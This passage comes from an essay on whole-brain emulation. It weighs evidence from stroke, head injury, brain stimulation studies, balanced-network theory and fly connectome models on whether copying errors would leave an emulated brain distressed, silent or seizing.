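Stangeland and colleagues cite estimates of about 16 million first strokes a year worldwide, with 5.7 million deaths. If 27% of the remaining 10.3 million people are depressed, that is about 2.8 million, or 17% of everyone who had a stroke. Whether to include the dead in that percentage depends on what would happen to an emulation with the same damage. Some stroke patients die because their brainstem stops controlling their breathing, and an emulation with that fault might be inactive. Others die weeks later of pneumonia, which an emulation can't get.

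Patients in a coma can't fill in a questionnaire, and patients with severe aphasia often can't either. Liu and colleagues rejected studies that excluded everyone with aphasia, but most of the studies they kept still included only mild and moderate cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of survivors can't be assessed. The true rate of depression among all survivors would then be about 23% if none of that 15% are depressed and about 38% if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on people who can't report how they feel.

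Missing patients could also distort the evidence on where the damage occurs. Of the 134 patients with psychosis whose lesion site Stangeland and colleagues could establish, 106 had damage only on the right and 19 only on the left. Ortega found right-sided damage in 14 of 17 case reports of mania. The right hemisphere may be more important for both conditions, but some left-sided cases may also be missing because nobody could diagnose them. Language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people, so left-sided strokes more often leave patients unable to describe a delusion or talk excitedly about their plans.

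### One lesion and errors everywhere

A stroke patient still has a great deal of healthy brain, and so can remember life before the stroke, notice what has been lost and tell a doctor. If an emulation has errors throughout, the parts needed to notice and report a problem are somewhat wrong too. Depending on the size of the errors, the emulation could feel less distress, or the same distress without being able to describe it clearly.

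The location of a lesion also matters a lot, as the figures for central pain show. Some lesions reduce distress. Damage to the insula, a fold of cortex, can take away the unpleasantness of pain, and Vietnam veterans with certain brain injuries were less likely than others to develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Strokes follow the arteries, so they damage some of these places far more often than others. Random and systematic errors in an emulation would affect all of them at once, and it isn't obvious whether distress would increase or decrease overall.

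Diffuse traumatic brain injury is a closer comparison for errors of this kind. In a car crash, a sudden rotation of the head can stretch and break long nerve fibres throughout the brain. Severe injury causes immediate coma, and some patients never regain consciousness. People with milder injuries may lose consciousness briefly or not at all, and many later report headaches, poor concentration and low mood.

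Nampiaparampil's *Prevalence of Chronic Pain After Traumatic Brain Injury* (2008) pooled studies and found that 75% of civilians with mild injuries had chronic pain, against 32% of those with moderate or severe injuries. This fits Mercier's idea that slight damage disturbs the mind and heavy damage shuts it down. The difference could also arise because severely injured patients may be less able to report pain, and because people with mild injuries often enter these studies after going to a clinic with a headache. Much of the pain comes from the neck and scalp, which an emulation may not have.

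Depression is at least as common after head injury as after stroke. Bombardier and colleagues (2010) followed 559 people who were hospitalized with a traumatic brain injury, and 53% met the criteria for major depression at some point in the first year. The figure for stroke is 38%, but the two groups can't be compared directly because people with head injuries are younger on average and more likely to have had alcohol problems or depression beforehand.

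Stein and colleagues (2019) found that six months after the accident, 21% of patients with mild brain injuries had probable post-traumatic stress disorder or major depression, compared with 12% of patients with orthopaedic injuries elsewhere in the body. The accident and its consequences alone might therefore explain more than half of the distress in the first group. The nine-point difference is a better estimate than the full 21% of what the brain injury added, although the two groups weren't perfectly matched.

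Mania seems less rare after head injury than after stroke. In *Secondary mania following traumatic brain injury* (1993), Jorge and colleagues followed 66 people with head injuries for a year. Six of them (9%) became manic at some point, and 17 had major depression soon after the injury, a ratio of only about three cases of depression to one of mania. The sample is small and comes from one research group. Head injuries often bruise the frontal and temporal lobes as well as tearing fibres, so the mania may come from the bruises. Still, the study suggests that the ratio for stroke won't carry over to every kind of damage.

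Stangeland and colleagues report that psychosis becomes more likely two to three years after a head injury, and that one large study of stroke found an average delay of about six months before psychosis began. If these delays depend on slow changes in the surviving tissue, a short test run of an emulation would miss psychosis, as it would miss spasticity.

Even diffuse injury matches only some copying errors. It breaks connections but doesn't add false ones, and no accident weakens every inhibitory synapse by the same amount. Alcohol withdrawal is closer to that kind of systematic weakening. Alcohol increases inhibition, and a heavy drinker's brain adapts by becoming less sensitive to inhibition. When the person suddenly stops drinking, inhibition is too weak across much of the brain. Anxiety and tremor usually come first, within a day or so, and in severe cases hallucinations and seizures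 follow.

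## What patients feel when the brain is stimulated at scattered points

A stroke patient may be depressed because the stroke damaged a mood circuit or because they lost their speech or their job. Electrical stimulation of the brain mostly avoids this ambiguity. When a doctor passes a weak current through a small patch of the brain, the current disrupts the patch's activity for a few seconds, and the patch then usually recovers. The patient has no lasting disability to grieve over and can say at once what the stimulation felt like.

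Doctors stimulate scattered points in the brains of people whose epilepsy doesn't respond to drugs. They do this before surgery to locate the tissue where the seizures start, which surgeons will remove, and any nearby tissue the patient can't do without. Surgeons insert thin electrodes into the brain, each less than a millimetre wide with a row of metal contacts along it, and leave them there for up to about two weeks. A doctor then passes current between two neighbouring contacts, typically 50 pulses a second for three to five seconds, and asks the patient what happened. If the patient noticed nothing, the doctor raises the current until they do or it reaches a safety limit. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield pioneered the systematic use of such stimulation in Montreal, as *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience* recounts.

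Electrical stimulation comes closer than any other human experiment to putting a local error into a working brain. *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the current directly affects about 500,000 cells. The current makes many of them fire together, much as injured cells do in epilepsy. It can also stop the stimulated patch from working normally, so that the patient can't speak or move their fingers properly. In an emulation, the equivalent would be a structured error in one small patch of an otherwise perfect copy.

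### How often patients notice anything

Fox and colleagues analysed stimulation at 1,537 sites on the cortex of 67 patients, leaving out sites with signs of epilepsy. Patients noticed some change at 37.3% of the sites analysed and nothing at the rest, even at the highest current the doctors were willing to use. How often they noticed a change depended strongly on which of the brain's large networks the site belonged to.

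| Network | Roughly what it does | Sites where patients noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Movement and touch | 55% |
| Visual | Sight | 52% |
| Salience | Picks out important events | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | Directs attention to the outside world | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | Planning and control | 32% |
| Limbic | Emotion and memory | 24% |
| Default | Memory, mind-wandering | 21% |

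In the visual network, 87% of the effects were visual, such as flashes of light, and in the somatomotor network, 89% were movements or bodily sensations. Emotions and memories came mostly from networks where stimulation rarely had any effect.

The silent sites received more current on average than the responsive ones needed, so weak current doesn't explain why patients felt nothing. Fox and colleagues suggest that neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond to similar things, so driving them together resembles a normal signal and the patient sees a flash. In the default network, neighbouring cells have more varied roles and long connections that may dissipate the current, so stimulation produces jumbled activity that the patient doesn't feel. If this is right, an error that scrambles a patch of an emulation would often go unfelt, and one that imitates a normal signal would be more noticeable.

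Whether a patient feels anything also depends on what the stimulated site is connected to. In the preprint *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) studied 660 sites on the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres in 63 patients. Sites where patients felt something lay millimetres from sites where they felt nothing, but only the responsive sites were connected to the posterior (back) part of the insula, which deals with the state of the body. An engineer who knew only the location of an error might therefore be unable to tell whether the emulation would feel it.

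### Fear, happiness and pain

*Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* (Soulier, Mauguière and colleagues, 2022), a study from Lyon, is the largest survey of emotional responses across the cortex. It covers 12,088 stimulations in 203 patients, counting each pair of electrode contacts once, at the lowest current that produced a response or, if none did, at the highest current tried. Emotions followed 115 stimulations (0.95%). Patients reported anxiety 91 times, fear 23 times and sadness once, and nobody reported a pleasant emotion.

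In 55 of the 115 cases, the patient reported no sudden odd feeling in the stomach or chest, which suggests that the fear was not always a reaction to such a feeling. Stimulation produced emotions most often in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's inner surface (3.4% of stimulations), the anterior insula (2.5%) and the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe (2.3%). None of the 652 stimulations in the occipital lobe, which handles vision, produced an emotion.

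Results differed in a larger group of patients in Beijing. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, reviewed 500 patients with about 10,000 contacts (a different Liu from the one who pooled the studies of depression after stroke). Stimulation produced emotions at 201 contacts. The researchers then excluded contacts in the area where seizures began, contacts that reproduced the patient's usual warning of a seizure, and contacts where abnormal firing continued after the current stopped. Of the 85 that remained, 35 produced fear, 6 anxiety, 7 depression and 37 happiness. Stimulation therefore produced unpleasant emotions at 0.48% of all contacts and pleasant ones at 0.37%.

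When the amygdala is stimulated, the emotions patients report are mostly unpleasant. In *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 48 patients who didn't know when the current was on and described their feelings in their own words. After the researchers excluded familiar seizure symptoms and stimulations that caused abnormal firing, 25 emotional responses from eight patients remained. Twenty-two of the responses were unpleasant, including fear, disgust and grief, and three were pleasant.

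In 164 patients with electrodes across the cortex, only 1.4% of 4,160 stimulations caused pain. All of the painful sites were in the posterior insula and the inner part of the parietal operculum, a neighbouring fold of cortex that covers the insula. Stimulation elsewhere caused no pain, even in regions that are consistently active on brain scans when people are in pain.

Pain can also occur without fear. In the preprint *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) stimulated 342 pairs of contacts in the insula in 50 patients. Patients felt pain or heat at 56 pairs, mostly towards the back. A few felt anxious when stimulated further forward, but none felt anxious at the sites that hurt, even when the pain was clearly unpleasant. The pain lasted only seconds, though, and the patients knew its cause. A fault that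 caused lasting pain in an emulation could cause fear as well.

### Why Lyon found no happiness

Emotions were rare in both the Lyon and Beijing studies, but the studies differ on whether any were pleasant. Part of the difference comes from how they counted. In the Beijing study, Liu and colleagues list many responses from the same region of the same patient at increasing currents. One patient has five entries for happiness, all from the left hippocampus, each at a different current between 2 and 5 milliamps. Counting each region of each patient once leaves 27 unpleasant responses and 15 happy ones. Counting patients, 21 had an unpleasant emotion and nine felt happy, including one who had both. The Beijing ratio of unpleasant to pleasant is therefore closer to two to one than to the raw 48 to 37.

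The choice of sites explains another part of the difference. Eight of the 37 happy responses in Beijing came from the thalamus and putamen, which lie beneath the cortex and outside the regions Soulier and colleagues mapped. But location can't explain all of it. The Lyon team stimulated the anterior cingulate cortex 464 times without producing any pleasant emotion, whereas an earlier study they cite, by Caruana and colleagues, found that 8% of stimulations there produced mirth or mirthless laughter. The Lyon team says it doesn't know why the results differ.

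The exclusions probably made the Beijing results look happier. Fear is a common warning of a seizure, so excluding contacts that reproduce a patient's usual warning is likely to remove more fear than joy. Soulier and colleagues excluded only stimulations inside a lesion and those followed by abnormal firing. The effect of strict exclusions probably shows in the amygdala results. Liu and colleagues list only two patients out of 500 who felt emotions during amygdala stimulation, whereas Zhang and colleagues found eight out of 48 at the same hospital, in overlapping years. Zhang's team kept contacts in the seizure area, which included the amygdala in 33 of their patients. So the Beijing exclusions may have removed much of the structure where stimulation most reliably causes fear. But the exclusions can't explain why Lyon found no happiness at all.

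The best explanation for why patients rarely reported pleasant feelings may be how they were questioned. The Lyon doctors asked about sensations throughout but had no standard questionnaire, and Soulier and colleagues suggest that patients may not have volunteered pleasant feelings. Someone in hospital with electrodes in their head is more likely to mention sudden dread than a slight lift in mood.

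The strength of the current also matters. Lai, Langevin and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated the amygdala and hippocampus of two war veterans who had post-traumatic stress disorder but not epilepsy. Two or three volts often produced euphoria or happy memories, while four or five volts mostly produced anxiety, anger or pain. Each man had a contact where stimulation felt good at four volts and bad at five. This suggests that the same fault in an emulation could feel good when it is small and bad when it is large, though two men with severe trauma are weak evidence for that. The experiment does show that strong emotional responses don't require an epileptic brain. It doesn't explain the disagreement between Lyon and Beijing, because the Lyon team counted responses at the lowest effective current, which ought to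 have favoured pleasant ones.

I think stimulation produces unpleasant emotions more often than pleasant ones, perhaps by about two to one across the brain and by more in the amygdala. Some of the Beijing patients may appear in more than one of these studies, so the studies may not be fully independent evidence. The imbalance may arise because alarm circuits respond more readily than others.

### From one patch to a thousand

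An emulation would have many errors, so the chance that at least one causes distress could be much higher than the chance for a single error. If each error acts like one stimulation and has an independent 0.48% chance of causing an unpleasant emotion, as in Beijing, the chance that at least one of 100 errors does so is about 38% (1 − 0.9952¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 errors it is 99%.

If we add the 1.4% chance of pain to the 0.48%, the chance that at least one of 100 errors would feel bad on its own rises from 38% to about 85%. Each error also has a 0.37% chance of producing a happy response, so the chance of at least one happy response is 31% for 100 errors and 98% for 1,000. An emulation with 1,000 such errors would almost certainly contain some that would feel bad on their own and some that would feel good, but the calculation doesn't show how the emulation would feel with all of them at once.

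The assumption of independence fails even in the Beijing data. The 500 patients had about 20 contacts each. If every contact had an independent 0.48% chance of producing an unpleasant emotion, about 46 patients would have felt one, but only 21 did. Some of the shortfall comes from repeated entries for the same region, and some may come from differences between people. If some brains are more easily frightened than others, 1,000 errors in a copy of a calm person could be less dangerous than calculated.

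Doctors also place electrodes where they suspect seizures begin, often near the amygdala and hippocampus, rather than at random. In the Lyon study, 45% of the stimulations were in the limbic regions, the insula, and the folds of cortex covering the insula. Stimulation produced emotions 1.5% of the time in those regions and 0.4% of the time elsewhere. If those regions made up a tenth of the cortex, which is a guess, errors spread evenly over the cortex would produce emotions about 0.5% of the time. That is about half the overall Lyon rate and close to the Beijing figure for unpleasant emotions.

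Each "error" in this calculation also directly affects about half a million cells, so a thousand stimulations would affect about 500 million, equivalent to 0.6% of the number of neurons in a human brain. A thousand wrong synapses would be a much smaller fault. An emulation could have millions of random mistakes without half a million neighboring cells ever misfiring together.

The current makes those cells fire in step, 50 times a second, and stops after a few seconds. A wrong synapse doesn't impose that rhythm, so its effects may be much weaker. But the fault lasts until somebody corrects it, and a few seconds may be too short for some kinds of distress to develop. Some of the veterans' responses appeared only a minute or two after the current came on. The fault could therefore become more distressing with time, although a brain with working plasticity might adapt to it.

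Errors interact, so their effects don't simply add up. Errors that weaken a circuit can offset errors that excite it. Errors too weak to be felt individually could be felt together, just as patients often notice nothing until the doctor raises the current. Enough errors could also push a whole network into a state that no single patch of errors would produce, such as a seizure.

Like stroke patients, the people in these studies had enough working brain to feel fear and recognise it. One of the veterans felt as if he were floating over places from his childhood but stayed fully aware of the hospital room and the people in it. An emulation with 1,000 faulty patches might not have enough working brain left to feel or recognise fear. But if it could still feel fear, it might be worse off than the patients, who knew that a doctor was causing the feeling and could stop it.

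A patient who reports nothing may still have been affected. Fox and colleagues' patients were resting during stimulation, so they might not have noticed a brief problem with planning or attention. For example, Parvizi and colleagues got no response at 87% of the sites they stimulated in the front tip of the insula, yet the same region became active when patients had to spot a rare target and stop themselves from clicking. An emulation with an error in such a region could be impaired without noticing anything wrong.

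Patients also sometimes report effects when they haven't been stimulated. When Fox and colleagues pretended to stimulate, patients reported an effect in 11 of 116 trials, although one person accounted for five of them. Lyu and colleagues had only three false reports in 1,837 such trials, or 0.16%. Even that rate would be a third of the 0.48% if all three were of unpleasant emotions, which is unlikely. Neither the Lyon nor the Beijing study describes any pretend stimulation, so some of the rare emotions they recorded may be false alarms.

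## How copying errors change network activity

The combined effect of many small copying errors, such as missing synapses, depends on how the rest of the network responds. The network may keep firing normally despite the errors, fall quiet or fire out of control.

### Errors in real reconstructions

Fly connectomes are the best guide to which errors to expect, because researchers have already built running models from them. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of an adult fruit fly's central brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Most of the simplifications and risks in this table apply to that model.

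| Error | How it arises | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Missed synapse | Software loses a thin branch | Mostly random |
| False synapse | Software joins two separate neurons | Random |
| Missing neurons | Poor images at the edge of the brain | Structured |
| Wrong sign (excitatory instead of inhibitory) | Software misjudges the transmitter | Random if it affects single neurons, structured if a whole cell type |
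| Wrong synaptic strength | Modellers guess it from the number of synapses | Systematic |
| No gap junctions (direct electrical contacts) | The images don't show them | Structured, because they link particular cells |
| No neuromodulators | Modellers leave them out | Systematic |
| No glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) | Modellers leave them out | Systematic |

Missed synapses are scattered at random, but each one lowers the synapse count. Proofreaders of a fly larva's connectome found signs that the software had left out connections. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that such omissions could be rare and still add up. If memories depend on which synapses exist, the omissions could erase or distort some memories, much like amnesia for events before an injury.

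In the mammalian cortex, a careless reconstruction would probably also lose more excitation than inhibition. Most excitatory synapses there sit on spines, tiny knobs joined to the neuron's branches by very thin necks, and tracing software often misses these necks. Inhibitory synapses mostly sit directly on the branches or on the cell body.

Mistaking an excitatory neuron for an inhibitory one, or the reverse, is a large error because it usually affects every synapse the neuron makes. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate. About 24% of fly neurons probably use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor on the receiving neuron, as Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) note in *Connectomes*. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons should be easier to tell apart in mammals, where their synapses usually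 look different under the microscope.

The clearest systematic error is in synaptic strength. Shiu and colleagues estimated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, chosen so that the taste of sugar drove a feeding muscle at a plausible rate. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, little is known about how synapse counts relate to real strength, and the relation need not be linear. If it isn't, the constant misestimates the strength of thousands of connections in the same way.

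Running the model adds further errors. Linssen and Koene mention that some models store their numbers in 8 bits or fewer to save memory. Rounding each synapse's strength to the nearest available value causes random errors, while always rounding down makes every synapse slightly too weak.

Some systematic errors would not change a network's activity. Researchers discovered that the images used to map the fly brain had left and right swapped. A mirrored brain has the same wiring, so its activity would be the same.

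### Why a 5% error can do more than a 30% error

Even a shared 5% error in inhibition could matter a great deal, because cortical activity seems to depend on a close balance between excitation and inhibition. If a cortical neuron had only excitatory inputs, its thousands of synapses would keep it firing close to its maximum rate, but real cortical neurons fire irregularly and mostly slowly. The usual explanation is that they are in a balanced network, where strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel and random fluctuations in what remains set off the spikes.

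Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (1996) that large networks settle into this state on their own if each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others and the connections are fairly strong. Fairly strong means that if each neuron has K excitatory and K inhibitory inputs, each input has a size of 1/√K thresholds, where one threshold is the push a resting neuron needs to fire. With K = 1,000, one input is worth about 0.03 thresholds, so 32 excitatory inputs arriving together are enough to fire the cell. All 1,000 together would deliver 32 thresholds, and inhibition has to cancel nearly all of that.

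Now suppose that each of the K = 1,000 inhibitory inputs has an independent error, typically 30% of its strength. Each error is then typically 0.3/√K thresholds. The sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of their number, so the total is typically √K × 0.3/√K, or 0.3 thresholds. K cancels out, so the total is the same for a neuron with 10,000 inputs.

If every inhibitory input is instead 5% too weak, each error is 0.05/√K thresholds and all the errors are in the same direction. They add up to K × 0.05/√K = 0.05√K thresholds, which is 1.6 for K = 1,000 and 5 for K = 10,000. When K is 1,000, the total shared error is about five times as large as the total random error, even though it is only a sixth as large at each synapse.

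Both figures assume that every input fires once within the few milliseconds over which the neuron adds up its inputs. If only a tenth of them do, the average shifts are about 0.03 and 0.16 thresholds, and their ratio is the same.

Random errors also add to existing variation. In a randomly wired network, some neurons happen to receive more connections than others. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) gives the general rule that average excitation and inhibition grow with √K, while the differences between neurons stay at about one threshold. A random error of 0.3 thresholds would widen a spread of 1 threshold by only about 4%.

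The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the cancelling excitation and inhibition are large. *What is the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex?* (Ahmadian and Miller, 2021) reviews evidence that the two cancel only loosely in the cortex, leaving a net input about as large as either one. If a neuron received excitation of three times its firing threshold instead of 32 times, a 5% error in the matching inhibition would shift its net input by only 0.15 times the threshold. Shared errors would still have a larger effect than random ones, but neither effect would be dramatic.

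### How firing rates readjust

Even in a tightly balanced network, a shift of 1.6 thresholds wouldn't last. Neurons with too little inhibition fire more, which drives the inhibitory neurons harder, and these then inhibit the whole network more strongly. According to van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky, the network reaches a new balance faster than a single neuron adds up its input. Unlike homeostatic plasticity, this doesn't require any synapse to change, so it could also happen in an emulation with fixed synapses.

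A small example shows when this works. Let E and I be the average firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with 1 as the normal rate of each. Balance requires that the total input to each type of cell is close to zero. With strengths made up for illustration:

- Excitatory cells: 1 + E − 2I = 0
- Inhibitory cells: 0.8 + E − 1.8I = 0

In each line, the plain number is the input from outside the network, and the other terms are excitation and inhibition from within. E = 1 and I = 1 satisfy both equations. Changing the strengths and solving again gives the rates in a faulty copy.

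| Error in the copy | Excitatory rate | Inhibitory rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| All inhibitory synapses 5% too weak | 1 | 1.05 |
| Only those onto excitatory cells 5% too weak | 2.8 | 2 |
| Only those onto excitatory cells 10% too weak | No balance possible | No balance possible |
| Only those onto excitatory cells 12.5% too strong | 0 | 0.44 |

The standard example of a systematic error, with every inhibitory synapse 5% too weak, is almost harmless here. The inhibitory neurons fire 5% faster and the excitatory ones fire exactly as before. But if only the inhibitory synapses onto excitatory cells are 5% too weak, the excitatory rate nearly triples. If they are 10% too weak, the equations have no solution, and activity climbs until something else limits it. If they are 12.5% too strong, the excitatory cells fall silent.

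Modellers could easily make this kind of lopsided error, because they may estimate strengths separately for each type of connection. It falls between a systematic and a structured error, since it affects the whole brain but only one type of synapse. The most important factor seems to be whether the error changes the relative strengths of the connection types.

The made-up strengths leave a narrow margin, and other values would leave a wider one. *Continuous parameter working memory in a balanced chaotic neural network* (2015) describes networks that reach balance over a wide range of parameters and whose average firing rates rise and fall in proportion to the outside input. A copied network may also fail to readjust because it lacks the inhibitory cells that would have to respond.

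Readjustment also can't correct random errors. It changes the firing of whole populations, so it can't fix one neuron that gets 0.3 thresholds too much input and a neighbour that gets 0.3 too little. The copy's average activity would be normal, but some cells would be too active and others too quiet. Whether the emulation would lose a memory or a skill as a result depends on what those cells did, which a theory of randomly wired networks doesn't cover.

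Engineers couldn't detect these errors by comparing individual spikes. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky (1998), in *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, found that the balanced state is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start soon produce entirely different spikes. Even a copy with no errors except rounding would soon fire differently from the original. It would be more useful to compare average firing rates, rhythms and responses to the same stimulus.

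### Silence, saturation and synchrony

Brunel (2000), in *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons*, worked out which kinds of activity a simple network can have. Four-fifths of his model neurons are excitatory, as in the cortex, so each neuron receives four excitatory inputs for every inhibitory one. Excitation and inhibition within the network therefore cancel when an inhibitory synapse is four times as strong as an excitatory one. Brunel varied this relative strength and the amount of input from outside the network.

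| Strength of an inhibitory synapse | Weak outside input | Strong outside input |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 times an excitatory one | Almost silent or near the maximum rate, depending on how the run starts | Near the maximum rate, with regular firing |
| More than 4 times an excitatory one | Almost silent, or irregular firing with slow waves across the network | Irregular firing at low rates, with fast waves if the input is very strong |

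Only the irregular, low-rate firing in the bottom right corner looks much like a healthy, awake cortex. Near the maximum rate, neurons fire almost as soon as they have recovered from the last spike. Recovery takes 2 milliseconds in this model, so they could fire up to 500 times a second, whereas most cortical neurons fire a few times a second. If all signals also take the same time to arrive, the neurons split into a few groups whose members fire together.

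In Brunel's equations, the effect of a 5% error depends on where the network is on this map. In the low-rate state, the firing rate is roughly proportional to 1 divided by (g/4 − 1), where g is the strength ratio. If g is 5 and the copy's inhibition is 5% too weak, g becomes 4.75 and the rate rises by a third. If g is 4.2, the same error lowers it to 3.99, and because that is below 4, firing jumps to near the maximum. The error does more damage here than in the earlier two-equation example because Brunel's excitatory and inhibitory neurons are identical and fire at the same rate, so inhibition can't rise without excitation rising too.

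A loss of outside input pushes the network towards silence. In Brunel's network, each neuron has 4,000 outside synapses, which must each receive about 1.25 spikes a second to bring the average cell to threshold without input from within the network. If the rate in the original brain were 1.5 times that and the copy lacked a third of the outside fibres, the input would drop to exactly this level and activity would be much lower. *A theory for self-sustained balanced states in absence of strong external currents* (2025) shows mathematically that without strong outside input, excitation and inhibition still balance, but firing shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of connections per neuron, so highly connected networks become almost silent.

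Early emulations may well cover only part of a brain, such as a block of cortex, with most of its long-range fibres cut. They may also lack neuromodulators and be missing more excitatory than inhibitory synapses. These omissions all make silence more likely.

Other models have started at the opposite extreme. *Memory replay in balanced recurrent networks* describes a simulated network that stores sequences of memories. Built in the obvious way, the network produced huge bursts of activity across the whole population, which the paper calls epileptiform. The researchers stopped the bursts by letting the inhibitory synapses onto excitatory cells adjust until the firing became irregular again. An emulation could use a similar rule, which would leave the excitatory synapses as copied but overwrite many of the inhibitory ones.

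Seizures in living brains usually end within minutes, partly because the firing causes acid and adenosine to build up around the cells, which dampens activity. An emulation that leaves out this chemistry could keep firing near its maximum rate until somebody stopped the run. Whether it could feel anything in that state is a separate question.

### Similar activity from different circuits

All these calculations treat the original brain's values as the only correct ones. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) tested how precise the values need to be. They simulated a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, in which three model cells have to fire repeatedly in a fixed order. They combined 150 sets of cells with 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths, ranging from zero to very strong, to make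 20,250,000 versions of the circuit.

About 4 million versions of the circuit, or 20%, produced roughly the right rhythm. About 450,000, or 2.2%, also matched recordings from living animals on every measure the researchers checked. Some of these had very different synapses and cells but almost indistinguishable rhythms.

An emulation doesn't need exactly the original's values, since many combinations work. But 80% of the versions failed even the loose test, so a modeller who picks plausible values one at a time will usually end up with a circuit that doesn't work. The study covered the whole range of strengths and didn't look at small departures from a working circuit, so the 80% doesn't estimate how often copying errors would break one. The circuit also has only three cells and lacks the kind of balance found in cortex.

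Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the case where a network's wiring is known but its other properties are not. They trained an artificial "student" network to match what a "teacher" network did, with the teacher standing in for a real brain. The student had the same connections as the teacher but different neuron and synapse properties. It could often do the teacher's task with quite different internal activity. When they also trained it on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the other neurons usually came to match as well.

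That makes recordings more valuable than further improvements to the wiring, at least once the wiring is good. It also shows how an emulation could behave normally while its internal activity, and perhaps its experience, is wrong. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar gave their student network perfect wiring. A student with missing synapses might need many more recordings, or might never match its teacher.

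### What happens in models built from real wiring

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues is one of the few whole-brain models in which researchers have deliberately altered the connection strengths and measured the effect. When the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, the signal in every run reached a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the signal reached that neuron in only 1 of 100 runs.

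Shuffling the strengths this way nearly always caused a loss of function. A complete shuffle is far worse than any plausible copying error, though, and the milder changes had much smaller effects. Of the original model's 164 predictions that could be checked against experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. Making all synapses 30% weaker reduced this to 85%, and making them 30% stronger reduced it to 88%. Halving the strength of inhibition gave 88%, and increasing it by half gave 89%.

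These results offer only limited reassurance, because the test was lenient. When the researchers changed the strength of all synapses, they also adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Many of the predictions were also easy to get right, because they concerned cells that have no effect on the proboscis. Leaving out the experiment that contained most of these cells reduced the original model's accuracy from 91% to 84%.

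More importantly, every neuron in the fly model has a resting firing rate of zero, and even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Inhibiting a neuron that isn't firing has no effect, so halving the inhibition changes very little. In a balanced cortex, neurons are always active and inhibition constantly restrains them, so the fly model's tolerance of a 50% error is almost no evidence of how well the cortex would tolerate a 5% one.

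The silence also prevents cells from becoming active when inhibition is removed. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model did not reproduce this. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits a second cell that normally inhibits a third, so activating Phantom lets the third cell fire. In the model the second cell is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. An emulation with this fault would be quieter than the animal, and might seem safer than a more accurate one.

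Changing glutamate from inhibitory to excitatory in the model had a more worrying effect. A bitter taste no longer suppressed the feeding response. In a separate test of 106 cell types, the share of false alarms, where the model extends its proboscis and the real fly doesn't, rose from 1% to 16%. This is the closest thing in the fly work to a positive symptom, and it came from one wrong assumption that removed the inhibitory effect of a whole class of neurons. There is no reason to think the model felt anything.

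*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a preprint on the fly larva, finds that the number and strength of a neuron's connections determine the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring determines where signals go. If this holds in larger brains, errors that scramble the wiring but preserve each neuron's number and strength of connections would leave a copy with normal levels of activity but garbled content.

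Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the fly's visual system in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They kept the wiring fixed and tuned the properties of neurons and synapses until the network performed a visual task. The network then predicted which cells respond to motion. Kyllmann and Keesey take the need for tuning as some of the clearest evidence that wiring limits activity without determining it. They also describe a model of the fly's nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, which predicted that a previously untested neuron would drive rhythmic leg movements. When experimenters stimulated that neuron in real flies, they saw these movements.

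The roundworm ought to be the easiest case, with 302 neurons and a wiring diagram about 40 years old. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models with simulated bodies now reproduce particular behaviours. But Shiu and colleagues cite measurements in living worms showing that the wiring poorly predicted how activity spread between neurons, because some signals travel outside synapses. A worm model without those signals has a systematic error even if every synapse is correct.

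For the mouse, the best data come from a piece of visual cortex in which researchers recorded nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons and then mapped their connections. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks whose starting weights and layout reflect this wiring, and which did better on decision-making tasks than networks without it. But training changes the weights, so the finished networks aren't copies of the mouse's cortex, and their success doesn't show how a faulty copy would behave. A model that kept the mouse's measured wiring and fired continuously would be much better for testing the effect of a 5% error in the inhibition of excitatory cells.

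## Whether damaged networks fail gradually or settle into distress-like states

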